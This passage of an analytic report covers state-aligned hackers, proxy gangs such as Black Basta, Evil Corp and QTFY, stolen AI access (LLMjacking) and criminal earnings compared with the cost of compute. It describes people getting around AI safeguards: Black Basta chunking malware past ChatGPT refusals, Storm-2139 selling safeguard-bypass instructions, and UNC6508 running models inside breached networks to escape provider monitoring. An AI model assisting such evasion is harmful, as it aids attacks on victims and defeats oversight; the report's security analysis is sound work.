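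Iran's shortage of compute hardly affects the uses of AI that Google has seen. A model can find an address or translate an email in a few seconds, and the model ran on Google's chips. If Google closes the accounts, APT42 can open new ones or use a downloaded model, since small open models translate well and run on a single chip.

The defenders' majority of compute doesn't help much either. A convincing email in good Arabic or Hebrew has to fool only one person, who may be a dissident or an academic with no security team. Google and other email providers could put a lot of compute into checking incoming messages, but a polite first email asking for a meeting contains nothing malicious to find.

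Politics seems to affect the amount of Iranian hacking more than technology does. In its review of early 2026, Trend Micro observed that Iran-aligned operations escalated with tension in the region. Google had expected these operations to be "semi-deniable", deliberately mixing espionage and sabotage with what looks like the work of independent activists. Deniability makes it harder to hold the government responsible, and so harder to deter its attacks.

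### Could China turn them into a larger bloc?

Trend Micro's *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025* uses a think-tank label, the "Digital Autocracy" bloc, for an informal alignment of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If the four pooled their resources, the three smaller states' compute disadvantage against the rest of the world would shrink from a factor of perhaps 1,000 to about six, roughly the same as China's disadvantage alone.

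North Korea, Russia and Iran would add almost nothing to China's total compute, so the danger is that China's compute could reach states with less to lose. China sells goods to most of the countries it spies on and has reasons for restraint that North Korea mostly lacks. If China let North Korea use 0.1% of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates it has, that would be 2,800, enough for about 800 attack runs a day on the earlier assumptions. Chinese companies are short of chips and would be reluctant to give any up, but 0.1% is too little for the shortage to prevent this.

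North Korea, Russia and Iran can already use Chinese models without anyone's help. APT28 did not need permission from Beijing or Alibaba to use Qwen, and a group that downloads a model leaves no customer record in China. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing future models, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded. LAMEHUG therefore shows that a Russian group found a Chinese model useful, but it isn't evidence of whether the Chinese state approved.

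Renting Chinese cloud capacity to these states' hackers would be better evidence of a bloc, because the provider could see the customer and Beijing could order it to stop. There is hardly any public evidence that Beijing either allows or prevents such rentals. Most documented cases involve Western services. In 2025, groups from all three countries misused Gemini, according to iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*, and APT28 used a Western platform even to reach a Chinese model. Hackers would have less reason to risk using an American company's service if Beijing were offering them generous access to its clouds. This is only weak evidence against such access, since American companies publish what they find on their own systems and Chinese companies rarely do.

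The Chinese launderers are the clearest sign that North Korea gets practical help from inside China, or at least from Chinese criminals. People willing to launder billions in stolen cryptocurrency for North Korea would probably also rent it servers or pass on chips for a fee. But it isn't clear whether Beijing tolerates the launderers or has failed to stop them, and it would be just as unclear with a cloud company that rented to a North Korean front.

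China has reasons to keep any such help small and deniable. Its companies still depend on foreign chips, and proof that they were supplying North Korean hackers would give the United States a strong argument for tighter export controls. But a few hundred chips rented through a front company would be very hard to detect, and would be plenty for the kinds of attack these three states have carried out so far.

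## Ransomware gangs and hacking contractors that states tolerate or hire

Governments can also distance themselves from an attack by leaving it to private hackers. A hacking group is a proxy if its attacks serve a state that can deny responsibility for them. The state may only tolerate the group, or it may protect the members from arrest, give them occasional jobs or employ them. The majority argument depends on how much of the state's strength the group can use, because a gang on its own has little compute and has to fear the police.

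### Conti and Black Basta

Ransomware gangs break into networks, lock or steal files, and demand payment. Many work from Russia, and their leaked messages are some of the best evidence of how the authorities there treat them.

Conti's messages leaked in early 2022. The Intercept (2022) concluded from them that the gang was an independent criminal business without formal ties to the Russian government. But it may have done at least one job for the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Rapid7 (2022), a security company, found a chat from April 2021 that suggests the FSB paid some of the gang's costs and wanted files on the opposition leader Alexei Navalny from Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists. After the leak, Bellingcat's director said the group had received a warning that a crime group had hacked one of its contributors on the FSB's orders. The warning fits the chat well,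 but neither proves that the FSB gave an order.

More than 200,000 chat messages from Black Basta, a successor to Conti, leaked in February 2025. According to Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks*, the gang had two offices in Moscow, spent about $2,000 a week on their kitchens and held its New Year parties at expensive restaurants. This suggests that its members did not expect to be arrested.

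Black Basta's leader also claimed to have friends at the top of the Russian state. Armenian police detained a Russian named Oleg Nefedov in June 2024, and he was free again within days. German authorities have since identified him as the group's leader and believe he lives in Russia, according to TechNadu's *German Authorities Identify Black Basta Ringleader*. In the chats, the leader says that he asked Russian officials for a "green corridor" and that they flew in to get him out. Computer Weekly reports that Armenia released him because a legal deadline passed. Nobody has said why it passed, so Russian officials may have arranged the delay, or the leader may have made up their involvement.

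Toleration seems to be conditional. Communications of the ACM describes an informal code among Russian-speaking criminals against attacking targets at home. In March 2024, a colleague told Black Basta's leader that the FSB was looking for him over attacks on "friendly countries". He replied that the gang sometimes probed Chinese networks but never locked anything there. The colleague had heard this from a member of another gang, so the claim is third-hand, but the leader evidently found it believable.

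### Evil Corp

The UK's National Crime Agency reported in *Evil Corp* (2024) that, before 2019, Russian intelligence services tasked Evil Corp with cyberattacks and espionage against NATO allies. Evil Corp was a Moscow family business that extorted at least $300 million over more than a decade. Its founder, Maksim Yakubets, handled the contacts with officials.

The agency does not name any operation or victim, so outsiders can't check the claim or tell how much of the gang's time went into this work. Its paper also mentions a more specific case, the 2017 US indictment of two FSB officers for directing criminals who broke into 500 million Yahoo accounts.

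In December 2019 the United States sanctioned Evil Corp and indicted some of its members. Eduard Benderskiy, Yakubets's father-in-law and a former high-ranking FSB officer, then used his influence to protect the gang. He provided senior members with security and made sure that the Russian authorities did not pursue them. The Record notes that he does not appear to hold an official post now, which makes it harder to say that the state itself protected them.

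The sanctions still hurt the gang. It gave up Dridex, its main malware, and its members dropped online accounts, restricted their movements and began to distrust each other. One later attack brought in a $40 million ransom, the largest on record at the time, but the agency says the gang's success and influence have dwindled since late 2019.

### QTFY, a contractor for Chinese intelligence

On August 26, 2026, the US government announced that it had seized the internet domains behind two Chinese hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) attributes both to QTFY, a state-sponsored group of hackers employed by a private company, Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology.

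The company's main clients were China's Ministry of State Security, which runs civilian intelligence, and the People's Liberation Army. The news site The Bureau reports that an FBI affidavit describes payments from the ministry, and that some of the hackers were former soldiers who used their army contacts to win contracts. QTFY also had customers outside the government, according to The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*, and it bought and sold access to victims' networks on freelance markets.

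The technical details come from *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory by the FBI, the National Security Agency and CNMF, a US military cyber unit. QScan searched the internet for weaknesses. A central server handed out tasks to a pool of rented machines, mostly outside China, and a second server collected the results. Some tasks just copied web pages, while others tried to break in with one of more than 200 ready-made exploits. On one day in 2024, QScan processed over two million tasks. QTFY kept the results of nearly a decade of scanning in a database, so when a new flaw became public, the hackers could look up who was exposed.

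QTRouter hid where the attacks came from. QTFY took over badly secured home routers, cameras and other devices in more than 130 countries. QTRouter passed the hackers' traffic through these devices, rented servers and commercial proxy services, so an attack from Nanjing could appear to come from a house near the victim. Chinese government staff apparently used QTRouter too, since investigators found traces of them in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan.

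The advisory lists a sample of QTFY's targets over eight years, including these:

| Date | Target | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Department of Energy | Scanned, no entry |
| August 2019 | NASA, Federal Reserve, Department of Justice | Attacked through a known flaw; NASA had already fixed it |
| March 2020 | Department of Health and Human Services | Scanned, no entry |
| May 2024 | More than 300 organizations in the US and elsewhere | Data stolen |
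| September 2024 | Three Department of Energy laboratories, National Institutes of Health | Attacked through previously unknown flaws; The Bureau reports that the hackers got in |
| March 2026 | US Senate, a hospital system | Scanned, no entry |
| June 2026 | A US election system | Scanned, no entry |

The Justice Department's release calls NASA, the Federal Reserve and the Senate "victims" of QTFY's intrusions, which is misleading for at least NASA and the Senate. The Hacker News (2026) quotes the same sentence with the word "targets", which fits the advisory better. The last target on the list is the election system, in June, but some of QScan's servers were still active in August.

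The seizure disabled both platforms because their code contained the addresses of three domains, which they needed to communicate and to verify logins. The US government used a money laundering law to take the domains. It argued that by paying to register them, including one fee of $85.70, the hackers had sent money from China into the United States to promote a crime.

QTFY can probably rebuild, since losing the domains did not take away its programmers or exploits, and it had already moved QScan to a new domain in December 2025. Uren (2026), in *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting*, describes a cycle in which the United States finds and disrupts these networks and China rebuilds them. In September 2024, American authorities disrupted a network of more than 200,000 hijacked devices run by another Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group. The network had operated for over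 four years. They had disrupted a different network in 2023, and its sister network has since more than doubled in size.

### How much AI these groups use

The only public evidence of QTFY's use of AI is one sentence in the advisory, which says that the group had been "heavily researching and integrating AI into their processes" for two years but doesn't name a model or a task. Kang Lee points out that people engineered QScan years before anyone thought of giving such work to an AI agent.

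Adding AI to QScan would be cheap. If a model read 10,000 tokens for each of QScan's two million daily tasks, it would use 20 billion tokens a day. This would cost around $240 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the UK institute's price of about $1.19 per 100 million tokens, and about $9,200 with GLM-5.2, at $46 per 100 million. It is unclear whether QTFY does anything like this.

Black Basta's use of ChatGPT is much better documented, but the messages that document it date from 2023 and 2024. The gang's leader bought ChatGPT accounts on an online marketplace and shared them with his staff. One member accidentally logged in to a computer that a victim's employee was using, then had ChatGPT write a message that passed the login off as a routine network check. When security software began to detect some of the gang's malware, the leader told a programmer to have ChatGPT rewrite it in another programming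 language, and to paste the code in pieces if ChatGPT refused.

Gangs have probably gone well beyond this by now, because Anthropic found in 2026 that every class of attacker it investigated had started using AI agents. That finding doesn't show that any state supplied a gang with AI.

The closest documented case of a state lending tools involves ordinary software. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, thinks the Ministry of State Security very likely develops hacking tools for its own officers and their proxies. It bases this on BIETA, a research institute that it considers almost certainly part of the ministry. The company QTFY, by contrast, mostly gave help to the state rather than receiving it.

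### When a state is responsible for private hackers

International law normally doesn't hold a state responsible for what private groups and individuals do. The main exception is Article 8 of the UN International Law Commission's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). It makes a private group's conduct an act of the state if the group is "acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of, that State". Lawyers generally regard the article as customary law, which binds all states.

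The legal scholar Kubo Mačák, in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility*, argues that instructions, direction and control are three separate tests, and that meeting any one is enough to attribute conduct to a state. Many lawyers treat direction and control as a single test. Mačák also thinks the control test is far too strict.

This strict test goes back to a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice on the contras, rebels whom the United States had paid, trained and armed to fight Nicaragua's government. The court refused to treat the rebels' abuses as American acts because the United States had not had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. But it found that the United States had broken the law by arming and training the rebels.

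By this reasoning, a state that lent a gang AI chips would not be responsible for each of the gang's attacks, but the lending could still be illegal. It isn't settled whether lending compute is more like supplying weapons or supplying money, which the court treated as less serious.

If the National Crime Agency is right, Evil Corp's jobs for Russian intelligence were acts of the Russian state, because the gang was following instructions. Its ordinary ransomware attacks and Black Basta's were not, even if the FSB knew about them. QTFY's contract work for the Ministry of State Security would count as China's, but its work for private customers would not. Article 8 isn't needed to attribute Chinese officials' own use of QTRouter to China, since a state is always responsible for its own officials.

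The same rule could soon apply to the United States. Uren reports that the Trump administration decided in August 2026 to recruit private hackers to act against cybercriminals. If these hackers attack a gang's servers on the government's instructions, the United States is responsible for what they do.

Article 8 does not cover toleration, so the legal argument about it concerns a different rule. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. Some governments, including France and the Netherlands, say this rule also binds states in cyberspace, so a state that knows about a gang must take reasonable steps to stop it. Others, including Britain, doubt that a specific binding rule for cyberspace exists yet. In 2015, twenty countries, including Russia and China, agreed on similar wording at the UN, but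 only as a voluntary norm.

Even where the duty applies, it depends on what the state knew and could reasonably have done. After the American indictments, Russia can hardly claim not to know about Evil Corp. It could still claim not to know about a newer gang, and the best evidence against that claim might be a chat log of uncertain origin.

### What a host state adds to a gang

A gang on its own has a small C_a in the inequality, and its q_a is usually no better than that of the best downloadable model. A host state could raise both.

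But a successful gang could pay for compute itself. By the earlier estimate, 280 H100s are enough for about 80 attack runs a day. Renting them at $2 an hour each costs about $4.9 million a year, so Evil Corp's $40 million ransom would have covered eight years. Lending compute would therefore matter most for groups that have not yet made much money.

Better models would be a more valuable gift, since a gang can't easily buy a model that its provider refuses to sell. A gang would also need a state's help to get a model that the state had stolen or kept secret. Intelligence services have a good reason to refuse, because these gangs are bad at keeping secrets. Conti and Black Basta failed to protect their own chats, so they would probably fail to protect stolen weights too.

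A more cautious state could keep the model on its own servers and let the gang use it from there. Like Anthropic, the state could then watch the gang's work and cut off its access. That would make the gang easier to control, but also make the state's denials less believable if the logs came out. A state that approved each target through such a system might even meet the strict test for control.

Immunity from arrest probably helps a gang most, because a gang that has to fear the police seldom has years to keep trying. The inequality leaves this out because it has no term for time. If an attacker has a 1% chance each month of breaking into a certain network, and the defender doesn't improve, it has an 11% chance of succeeding within a year and a 70% chance within ten years. QTFY failed to get into the Department of Energy's network in 2018, and six years later it used previously unknown flaws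 to attack three of the department's laboratories.

Defenders can also use time to their advantage. NASA escaped in 2019 because it had already installed the fix, and compute played no part in its success. Gangs that enjoy immunity at home still face some risks. After attacking Ascension, an American hospital operator, Black Basta decided to hand over the decryption key because it feared sanctions and American retaliation.

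### Is borrowed AI easier to hide?

Lending a gang AI would leave fewer traces for the victim to find than most other kinds of help. If a state gives a gang malware, investigators may find the same code in attacks by both. If it gives the gang access to a model in a government data center, the victim sees only the resulting attack, which can arrive through a relay like QTRouter. Records of who used the model stay in a country where foreign police can't collect them. A gang can also use AI to rewrite a borrowed tool, as Black Basta did with its own malware, so even shared code may become harder to recognize.

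Hackers and their hosts still make ordinary mistakes outside the attacks themselves. The FBI connected different parts of QTFY through Google accounts that shared recovery addresses, browser cookies and bank cards. This evidence did not depend on how the group carried out its attacks. A gang that borrowed a state's AI model would still need accounts, payments and people who talk to each other.

The best evidence of lending would be leaked chats about access to a government system, payments or contracts, or login records that tie the gang to a state's data center. Weaker evidence would be a gang suddenly carrying out attacks beyond the ability of any downloadable model, especially if it also stopped demanding ransoms and began attacking targets that interest its host state. But a simpler explanation for the sudden jump in ability could be that the gang bought or stole someone else's account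 for a top American model.

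## Stolen cloud accounts and resold access to AI models

A gang without a state to lend it a good model can steal access to one. Hijacked compute is cloud capacity or model access used through stolen accounts or keys. Security companies call the theft of model access LLMjacking, after large language models. Hijacked compute complicates the majority argument because the attacker is using chips that belong to the defenders.

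### How thieves get access

A program that uses a model over the internet sends an API key, a string of characters the provider uses to identify which customer to bill. Anyone who has the key can use the model at that customer's expense. Developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves collect them. Other thieves take over the account of an employee who manages a company's cloud services and use it to turn on access to AI models.

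Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated a number of these thefts in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group published Mandiant's findings that November in *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026). *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that in several cases the thieves were using AI services the victim had never activated.

Some people get free compute without breaking into anything. In *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 513 open-source projects that turn the free versions of AI products into services other programs can use. One project turns the customer support chatbot of the restaurant chain Chipotle into a coding assistant. Of the 62 AI services whose terms were available, 58 forbid at least one of the practices involved. About a fifth of the connections the team traced could switch between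 accounts, which lets a user draw on several free allowances.

Developers created 93% of these projects in 2026. That figure may overstate the growth if providers had older projects taken down, but the practice is clearly popular, since one project had more than 75,000 stars (bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. Most users are probably programmers trying to save money. A hacker could use the same software without any customer receiving an unexpected bill, because the provider bears the cost.

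### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that they had used keys stolen from its customers to get into the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes the group, which the company calls Storm-2139, as a small supply chain. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted them and sold access, often at several price levels, and users made images with them.

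By February 2025 Microsoft had named four of the alleged members, who appeared to live in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also traced two people to Illinois and Florida but did not name them, because they might face criminal investigations.

The group had collected the keys from public sources. It sold access along with instructions for getting around the models' safeguards, mostly to people who wanted sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) alleges that the defendants made thousands of harmful images and that some of their software also worked with other companies' AI services. The complaint does not accuse them of using the models to hack anyone else.

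There is no good public figure for how much compute they took. Someone emailed Microsoft's lawyers that one of the group's relays had over 3,500 users and that the operation might have stolen millions from Azure. This is weak evidence, because several of the emails the lawyers received came from suspected members trying to blame each other.

The court let Microsoft seize a website that the group needed. Like QTFY's hacking platforms, the group depended on American infrastructure, including .org and .net addresses that organizations in Virginia manage. When the court unsealed the case in January 2025, the group's members speculated about who the unnamed defendants were, turned on each other and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers.

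Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, credits the seizure with cutting off the group's revenue. The list includes arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt from two other cases, but no arrests for Storm-2139. Microsoft dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and an American court can do little to a defendant in Iran. The lawsuit probably ended this operation, but it did not stop others from starting.

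### Operation Bizarre Bazaar

The best-documented marketplace of 2026 was already selling access when the year began. Pillar Security, an AI security company, had set up honeypots, decoy servers made to look like unsecured AI systems. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) reports that the decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions in December and January, or nearly 1,000 a day.

Automated scanners found the exposed systems. Two to eight hours later, on average, machines tied to the marketplace tested which models each system offered and how well they worked. The marketplace then sold access to more than 30 AI providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price. It advertised on the chat services Discord and Telegram and accepted PayPal and cryptocurrency.

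The 35,000 sessions are a poor measure of what the marketplace stole. By late January, 60% of the traffic came from a separate campaign that focused more on the files and databases connected to the models. The sessions were also attempts on a honeypot, a decoy system, so they can't show how many real companies lost anything. The marketplace's testing machines and storefront are stronger evidence, although Pillar couldn't tell whether the marketplace ran the scanners or used other people's scan results.

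Mandiant found a similar division of labor among the thieves in its cases. Some specialize in breaking in, while others pool stolen keys and resell access through gateways that Google's researchers call "LLM Mixers" (Muncaster, 2026, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*).

### What victims and buyers pay

The cloud security company Sysdig was the first to publish the widely repeated figure of $100,000 a day. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) gave it as a potential cost to a victim, nearly three times the company's estimate from earlier that year. A real bill gave the figure some support. Sysdig reported in October 2024 that one victim had been charged $30,000 in three hours, a rate equivalent to $240,000 a day.

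Mandiant has since seen real bills with charges above $100,000 in a single day. At some organizations, the total reached $1 million before anyone revoked the thieves' access. These are the worst cases, and neither company has published an average, so a typical theft could be much smaller.

Buyers pay very little for stolen access. Sugue reports that one reseller in Mandiant's cases charged about $60 a month for unlimited use of advanced models and left a single victim with almost $1 million in costs. One attack run a day at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price of $168 would normally cost about $5,000 a month. A buyer who used a $60 subscription that much would pay about 1% of the normal price.

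Buyers of resold access may not get the model they paid for. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines unofficial sellers that make deceptive claims about which model they supply. A hacker who pays for a top American model and receives a cheap open one could have downloaded that model for free.

### A $100,000 bill in H100-hours

At $2 an hour, the rental price used in the earlier estimates, $100,000 pays for 50,000 H100-hours, or about 2,100 H100s running for a day. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the theft would take about 0.01% of the world's compute for that day.

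The real share is probably smaller, because thieves run up most of these bills in tokens, whose price includes the provider's margin, and because the world's compute has grown since 2025. To take 1% of the world's compute, thieves would need about 96 victims losing $100,000 each on the same day. Keeping that up for a year would cost the victims $3.5 billion, and it is hard to believe they would all keep paying.

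Hijacked compute is therefore a negligible share of the total, but it can greatly increase what a single attacker has. If a gang renting 280 H100s, as in the earlier example, added another 2,100 by theft, it would have more than eight times as much compute, and the defenders' total would barely change.

In the inequality, hijacked compute should be subtracted from C_d and added to C_a. Estimates of who owns the chips don't reflect this shift. If a thief runs a model on Microsoft's chips through a customer's account, Microsoft still owns the chips, and Epoch AI would still count them as American. Ownership figures therefore overstate the defenders' majority. The error is trivial relative to total compute but large relative to any one small attacker's compute. The attacker also runs the defenders' own models on the stolen compute, so q_a equals q_d for that portion, however poor the attacker's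 other models are.

The correction to the defenders' mobilized compute is even smaller, because few victims were using the stolen capacity for security. Attackers don't use all of it for hacking either. Storm-2139's customers generated images, and many people who pay $60 a month for a chatbot presumably want it for ordinary use. If only 1% of a $100,000 theft went into attacks, it would pay for about six runs like those in the UK institute's test.

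### Why steal what is cheap to rent?

Six runs would cost about $1,000, which most criminals could afford. Price matters more to an attacker who needs thousands of attempts or has not yet collected any ransom money. Some attackers already avoid the cost by using stolen access. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Bitsight, a security company, searched criminal forums and found an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen keys. John Hultquist of Google told Sugue that securing such accounts would also protect other organizations from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks".

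A well-funded attacker values a stolen cloud account more for its anonymity than for the money it saves. The provider's records show the victim's name and payment details, so investigators who trace an attack back to the account will first find a retailer or a bank that didn't know it was involved. If the attacker bought the access from a reseller, investigators then have to identify the reseller and obtain its customer records.

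Stolen accounts also give people access to models that no provider would sell them. Sysdig found that thieves were selling access to people banned by AI providers and to customers in sanctioned countries. North Korean and Iranian hackers probably gain more from this access than from the savings or the anonymity, because their models limit them more than their chips do.

A stolen key doesn't remove a model's safeguards. Storm-2139 had to build tools to get around them, and providers may watch more closely for hacking than for celebrity pictures. The most valuable account to steal would belong to a security company whose provider had relaxed the safeguards for its work.

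### How long stolen access lasts

Stolen access to a closed model still runs through a provider, which can notice the theft and end it, as Anthropic did with the state hackers who used Claude in 2025. Publicly known thefts have tended to be short. In one of Mandiant's cases, thieves sent more than 500,000 requests in less than eight hours, or more than 17 a second. A theft that cost $100,000 a day would take ten days to reach $1 million, or longer if it started slowly.

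Even eight hours can be enough for an attack, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack run took about five hours. Thieves can also move between accounts faster than defenders close them. One attacker in Mandiant's cases kept creating and deleting short-lived accounts while watching the victim's bill grow.

Resale markets outlast any single account because new keys keep leaking. The marketplace Pillar found was still operating when Cohen and Fogel published their findings at the end of January 2026. Its customers may never have noticed when one of the accounts behind it stopped working.

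Victims are also most likely to notice the short thefts. A reseller with many customers runs up an enormous bill, while a hacker who spends $168 a day could go unnoticed in a large company's normal spending. Theft of cloud computing for cryptocurrency mining suggests that a quieter thief might last for years. Sysdig describes one group, RUBYCARP, that had been using victims' resources for a decade.

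Spending caps, which Google's researchers recommend, work much better against resellers than against a careful hacker. A cap of $1,000 a day would cut a $100,000 theft by 99% but still leave enough for about six attack runs. The provider has to look at what the account is doing to catch that hacker, but the victim's legitimate work may hide the attack. Stronger logins would also help, as would restricting each key to the models the company uses.

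An attacker can also avoid the model's provider. Google suspects that UNC6508, an espionage group linked to China, installed an open-weight model inside cloud networks it had broken into, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*. SiliconANGLE notes that this hides the group's requests from the companies that monitor commercial models. The cloud company might notice unusual use of its machines, but it would not normally see the requests.

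A shortage of chips is an unlikely motive for a group linked to China. With a model inside the victim's network, the hackers can sort stolen files without first sending them abroad, which would create traffic that might expose the hackers. The same group had earlier kept its access to some research networks for more than a year. If it could run a model unnoticed for that long, the victims would be paying for the compute used to spy on them, and no AI provider could stop the group by closing its account.

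## What ransomware and scam compounds earn, set against the price of compute

Most criminals don't need to steal compute, because they can afford to rent it. Ransomware gangs collect close to a billion dollars a year, and online scammers collect tens of billions. A small part of that money would pay for more attacks than the gangs now carry out, but would rent only a tiny share of the world's AI chips.

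### Ransomware payments

The broadest count of ransom payments comes from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency to wallets it has linked to gangs. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports the company's 2025 figure as about $820 million, which Chainalysis expects to reach $900 million as it identifies more wallets. The headline is a little misleading because the drop is measured against the revised 2024 figure of $892 million. The first count for 2024 was $813 million, so payments were probably flat.

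FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, counted $734 million in ransomware payments reported by financial institutions for 2024, a third less than the year before, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026). This total excludes payments that no institution noticed or reported. Between 2022 and 2024, FinCEN recorded 389 incidents in health care, with $305 million in ransoms, or about $785,000 per incident. A few large payments raise that average, since about 60% of payments across all industries were $250,000 or less.

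The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts ransomware losses at $32.3 million. That is about 4% of Chainalysis's figure, and an average of less than $9,000 for each of the 3,611 complaints. The FBI calls the number artificially low. Some victims report an attack without giving a loss, others go directly to an FBI field office, and the total normally leaves out lost business and the cost of repairs. The total is therefore a poor measure of what the gangs earn, and even less reliable as a measure of the damage they do.

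### Fraud losses and scam compounds

Fraud brings in far more than ransomware. Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, and fraud made up 85% of the losses. Fake cryptocurrency investments alone cost them $7.2 billion. The FBI attributes these scams largely to criminal organizations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labor.

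Chainalysis counted at least $14 billion reaching scammers' cryptocurrency wallets worldwide in 2025. The $17 billion in the title of The Daily Hodl's *Crypto Holders Lost $17,000,000,000 to Fraudsters in 2025 As Impersonation Scams Explode* (2026) is a projection. BeInCrypto explains that Chainalysis's estimate for a given year has grown by an average of 24% by the next report, and the company assumed this would happen again. Even $17 billion is probably too low, because it leaves out payments by bank transfer, card or cash, and because the cryptocurrency investment losses that Americans reported to the FBI alone would make up more than 40% of it.

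The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) gives the largest estimate, $88.3 billion to $114.1 billion in scam losses in 2025. Koroleva (2026) reports in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy* that this covers losses in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand, while Fortune (2026) presents it as damage done by groups based in Southeast Asia. If Koroleva is right, the estimate includes losses to local scammers unconnected to any compound and excludes those of American victims, who lost at least $10 billion to Southeast Asian operations in 2024 by a US government estimate.

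An older UNODC estimate is more useful for the compounds' income. In 2025 the agency estimated that hundreds of industrial-scale scam centers made just under $40 billion a year in profit, as Fortune reported. Nobody audits scam compounds, so this estimate could be far off. UNICRI (2026), the UN's crime research institute, reports that at least 300,000 people work in the industry. If both numbers are right, annual profit averages about $130,000 per worker, which is high but believable because a single victim can lose their life savings.

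### The Prince Group

In October 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had charged Chen Zhi, who ran the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with conspiring to commit wire fraud and launder money. Prosecutors allege that he directed compounds across Cambodia where captive workers ran "pig butchering" scams, in which a scammer befriends a stranger online and talks them into a fake investment.

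Help Net Security's *U.S. seizes $15 billion in Bitcoin linked to massive forced-labor crypto scam* reports that the indictment describes trafficked workers behind barbed wire who scammed people under threats of violence, and ledgers in which Chen tracked the profits. Fox Business' *Billions in bitcoin seized by DOJ from massive 'pig butchering' crypto scam* reports that, according to prosecutors, the business made up to $30 million a day at its peak.

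The government also filed a civil forfeiture complaint, a lawsuit against property instead of a person, for 127,271 bitcoin it already held, then worth about $15 billion. That equals 500 days of the group's peak income, or about 18 years of ransom payments worldwide at the 2025 rate. Officials called the complaint the largest forfeiture action in the department's history.

The United States and Britain sanctioned the group the same day, and the U.S. Treasury also sanctioned 117 related businesses, mostly offshore shell companies. In January 2026 Chen lost his titles and Cambodian citizenship, and Cambodia arrested him and sent him to China. Other countries have since seized or frozen property worth billions.

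The network has still taken a long time to dismantle. In June 2026 the Treasury sanctioned nine more people and 26 companies. One target was Hu Xiaowei, said to be Chen's second-in-command, who had been sanctioned under an alias the previous October. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*, Hu ran a web of companies through subordinates in Hong Kong, and one of them had received millions of dollars that probably came from scam victims. In August, The Star's *Unmasked* (2026) identified several of Chen's alleged accomplices and found that they had held large assets in Singapore. *Thailand Seizes Millions of Disgraced Tycoon Chen Zhi's Assets* (Tomas, 2026) reports further seizures in Thailand the same month.

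### Turning the money into chips

At $2 an hour, $1 billion rents 57,000 H100s for a year, or roughly 0.3% of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents. The table applies the same price to what criminals earn and to two guesses at what they might spend on AI.

| Sum | H100s for one year | Share of world stock |
|---|---|---|
| $41 million (5% of ransom payments in 2025) | 2,300 | 0.01% |
| $400 million (1% of scam centers' annual profit) | 23,000 | 0.1% |
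| $820 million (all ransom payments in 2025) | 47,000 | 0.2% |
| $15 billion (the Prince Group bitcoin) | 860,000 | 4% |
| $40 billion (all of the scam centers' annual profit) | 2.3 million | 11% |

If an H100 now costs $4 an hour, every number in the last two columns halves. The shares are also smaller because the world stock has grown since the end of 2025.

The last two rows are not realistic budgets. The cloud industry would notice anyone renting 2.3 million H100s, and scam bosses have better uses for $40 billion. But the rows show that criminals as a group have a tiny share of compute mostly because they have little use for more. If the scam centers spent all their profit on chips, they would have almost as much compute as ChinaTalk estimates China has.

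The smallest budget, $41 million a year, pays for about 244,000 attack runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's $168 per run. That is 68 runs for every ransomware complaint the FBI received in 2025.

A gang could afford for most of those runs to fail. A ransom of $100,000 covers the compute for 595 runs, and 28% of ransomware victims paid in 2025, so the gang would break even on compute if about one run in 170 locked a victim's network. But it would still need access to a model that good, and buying more chips wouldn't provide that access.

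### How scammers and gangs use AI

Scammers mainly use AI to talk to people. The FBI describes fake profiles and romance scripts written by chatbots, cloned voices of relatives in distress, fake videos of celebrities recommending investments, and thousands of conversations that vary from victim to victim. Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million in losses in 2025, about 4% of all reported losses, and $632 million of that came from investment scams. The true share must be higher, since victims who never suspect a chatbot won't mention one.

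Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and they reported no losses. These complaints are weak evidence of how much the gangs use AI, because a victim can hear that a voice sounds odd but can't tell whether a model wrote the program that locked the files. Leaked chats and AI companies' own records are better evidence, and they show gangs using AI to rewrite malware and, by 2026, to run parts of their attacks.

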